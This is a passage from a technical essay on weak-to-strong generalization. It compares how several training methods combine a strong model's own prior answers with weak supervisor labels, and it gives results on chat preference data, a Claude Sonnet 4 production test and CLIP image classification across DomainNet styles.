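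The evidence is thin because it covers one method and two tasks that differ in more than the quality of the prior. The first method also lost half its PGR on code, so code may have been harder for any method. A better test would keep the mathematics questions and make only the prior worse, for example by reversing enough of its right answers to lower its accuracy to the level it had on code. If the second method then failed on mathematics, that would show clearly that it depends on the prior. This test would be a harsher version of the control run with a substitute prior.

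Wen, Qiu and colleagues did not report either method's accuracy for each of the four groups. On coding, that breakdown would show whether the second method lost accuracy mainly where the supervisor was right and the prior was wrong. Their code and datasets are public, so other researchers could calculate it.

### What the agents' methods take from each source

Five of the methods that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in detail use the two sources in quite different ways:

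| Method | PGR on chat | Use of the strong model's own knowledge | Use of the weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | 0.93 | A direction in its activations that may separate true from false; later, a reward for confident answers that stay the same when the options swap places | To decide which end of the direction is "true", to weight the training items, and as targets in a first round of training |
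| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Its prompted answers | As evidence, weighted by the supervisor's estimated reliability |
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Its embeddings, which help select half of the training items | As the only training targets |
| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | None beyond the starting weights | As the only training targets, with the most confident half first |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | None beyond the starting weights | To train students that relabel items they have not seen |

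Of these methods, only EM Posterior includes the prompted answers in the training target, and Overlap Density scored nearly as high without them. So a high PGR on chat evidently doesn't require training on those answers. But it also doesn't show that the students learned to correct their supervisor, because every student starts from the strong model's weights and may keep many of its old answers.

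Epiplexity includes the split-half relabelling suggested earlier as a fairer test. Its PGR is well above that of the hand-tuned methods, but it also softens the labels that were hardest to learn in a trial run, so the relabelling may not account for all of the improvement.

### How EM Posterior weighs the two answers

A blended target gives the prior the same weight k on every item. EM Posterior instead estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each item:

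1. Prompt the frozen strong model with several templates and with the options in both orders. Each time, record the margin between the two answers' log-probabilities. Three templates and two orders give six margins.
2. Convert the margins into a prior probability for each answer.
3. Describe the item by four features: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they favour the supervisor's answer.
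4. Fit a model that predicts the supervisor's error rates from these features, choosing the parameters that make the observed weak labels most probable. This step uses no true labels.
5. Combine the prior with the weak label by Bayes' rule, then sharpen the confident results and soften the uncertain ones.
6. Train the student on the resulting labels. Then estimate the error rates again, with the student's predictions among the features, and recompute the labels. Do this twice.

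Here is how the fifth step works on one invented item, before any sharpening or softening. The prior gives answer 1 a probability of 0.30, and the supervisor chooses answer 1. Let e be the supervisor's estimated error rate on this item. (The real method estimates a separate rate for each true answer.) Then

odds of answer 1 = (0.30 / 0.70) × (1 − e) / e

| Estimated error rate e | Probability of answer 1 in the new label | Answer favoured |
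|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.79 | The supervisor's |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 0.45 | 0.34 | The prior's |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | The prior's |

At an error rate e of 0.50, the weak label carries no information, and the new label equals the prior. The supervisor's answer gets the higher probability only if e is below 0.30, the prior probability of that answer.

The difficulty lies in estimating e. Without true labels, the method has to judge the supervisor largely by comparison with the prior, so it can mistake the prior's errors for the supervisor's. Suppose that on a set of similar items the prior gives answer 1 a probability of 0.9, but answer 1 is right on only 60% of them. Suppose also that the supervisor is always right. It then chooses answer 1 on 60% of the items, and with a single error rate the best fit comes from

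0.9(1 − e) + 0.1e = 0.6

which gives e = 0.375 for a supervisor that never errs. On the items where the supervisor correctly chooses answer 0, the odds of answer 1 are 9 × 0.375 / 0.625 = 5.4, a probability of 0.84. The method would replace all of these right labels with wrong ones. The features and the later rounds of training might limit the damage, but they too depend partly on the prior.

An uncertain prior does less harm than an overconfident one. If the prior is 0.5 on every item, the expected share of items labelled 1 is 0.5 whatever the supervisor's error rate e, so the weak labels can't be used to estimate e. Any estimate of e below 0.5 leaves the supervisor's answer in place, and the student trains on much the same labels as in plain weak-to-strong training. But a model may stay confident when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues found that elicitation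 methods were often overconfident on normative questions, which they used as examples of impossible tasks.

### The test on a production model

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness in chat. The best configuration improved held-out performance by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

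They explain that the model's margins were too weak to correct the labels meaningfully, which resembles the case of an uncertain prior. They suspect they elicited the model's preferences badly, because they only asked it to choose between A and B with a single token. They had not tried letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities of longer continuations.

Other work with the same model makes this explanation plausible. Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained a reward model on the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet's own labels for pairs of replies, then used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, so the pretrained model had usable preferences about chat replies. However, the two experiments used different data, and nobody has shown that a better prompt would have made EM Posterior succeed.

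Neither account names the method that failed on code, and it may not have been EM Posterior. Anthropic describes the two transferred methods as the agents' highest-performing, and EM Posterior's 0.78 on chat was lower than at least two other scores, 0.97 and 0.93.

### Image styles that CLIP recognises well or badly

The quality of the prior varies much more across image classification tasks. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a phrase for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog". This zero-shot answer is a natural choice for the prior prediction.

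Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used smaller image classifiers to supervise CLIP on DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. Their method stores one vector, or prototype, per class. Each prototype starts as CLIP's encoding of the phrase for that class, so the student initially gives CLIP's zero-shot answers. Training on the weak labels adjusts only the prototypes. One rival method trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image features with the same soft weak labels, but does not start from the zero-shot answers.

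The table also includes zero-shot accuracies for five of the styles, taken from *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The two teams may have used different versions of CLIP, so comparisons with the zero-shot column are approximate.

| Style | CLIP zero-shot | Supervisor | Linear classifier | Prototypes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
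| Infographics | 48.7% | 31.7% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 50.8% |
| Sketches | 64.2% | 52.3% | 59.9% | 64.0% | 66.6% |
| Clip art | 71.4% | 67.2% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 74.3% |
| Paintings | 59.3% | 67.9% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| QuickDraw doodles | 13.1% | 46.7% | 48.2% | 48.0% | 49.9% |

Starting from the prior helped most on infographics, where CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was far above the supervisor's. The prototypes beat the linear classifier there by 10.4 points. They had no advantage on QuickDraw, where CLIP's own answers were nearly useless.

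On infographics and sketches, the student's gain over its supervisor could come mostly from copying its own prior answers. For infographics, its PGR is 0.75, while copying them alone would give about 0.89. Paintings are better evidence of learning from the weak labels, because the student beat its supervisor by 3.9 points and CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by about 12, which it could not have done by repeating either source. On QuickDraw, the student beat its supervisor by 1.3 points and zero-shot CLIP by about 35, so nearly all of its improvement over zero-shot CLIP must have come from the weak labels.

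The choice of prompt and model version could change the conclusion about infographics. A second zero-shot test by Feng and colleagues gave 42.6% instead of 48.7%, and by that figure the student would score higher than its prior. Naming the style in the prompt raised the 48.7% to 52.6%, above the ceiling that Li, Erfani and colleagues measured.

Feng and colleagues also ran something close to an own-predictions control. They trained CLIP on its own confident zero-shot answers, with no supervisor, starting from the prompts that named the style. Accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.6 points on four of the five styles. On the fifth, QuickDraw, it went from 17.7% to 17.6%. CLIP's own answers there were too poor for self-training to help, whereas training on weak labels raised its accuracy to about 48%.

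The confidence loss also did badly on QuickDraw, where a linear classifier trained with it scored 30.6%, 16 points below the supervisor. Poor zero-shot answers don't explain this well, because the loss did even worse relative to the ceiling on infographics (18.4%), where CLIP's zero-shot answers were much better. The loss reinforces the student's current predictions rather than its zero-shot ones, and the supervisors were least accurate on these two styles, so the student may have been reinforcing mistakes it had just learned from them.

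Li, Erfani and colleagues also varied the supervisor, using five models with accuracies from 51% to 69% on clip art. The linear classifier's accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 71.5%, but the prototypes' accuracy stayed between 71.8% and 72.5%. (The paper labels the prototype results in this test "BLIP", another vision-language model, so the student may not have been CLIP.) A student whose accuracy barely changes across an 18-point range of supervisor accuracy may be good at averaging out label errors. Most of its score may instead come from its prior, since zero-shot CLIP gets about 71% on clip art. Repeating the test on QuickDraw would help separate the two explanations, because a student's prior answers there are almost all wrong.
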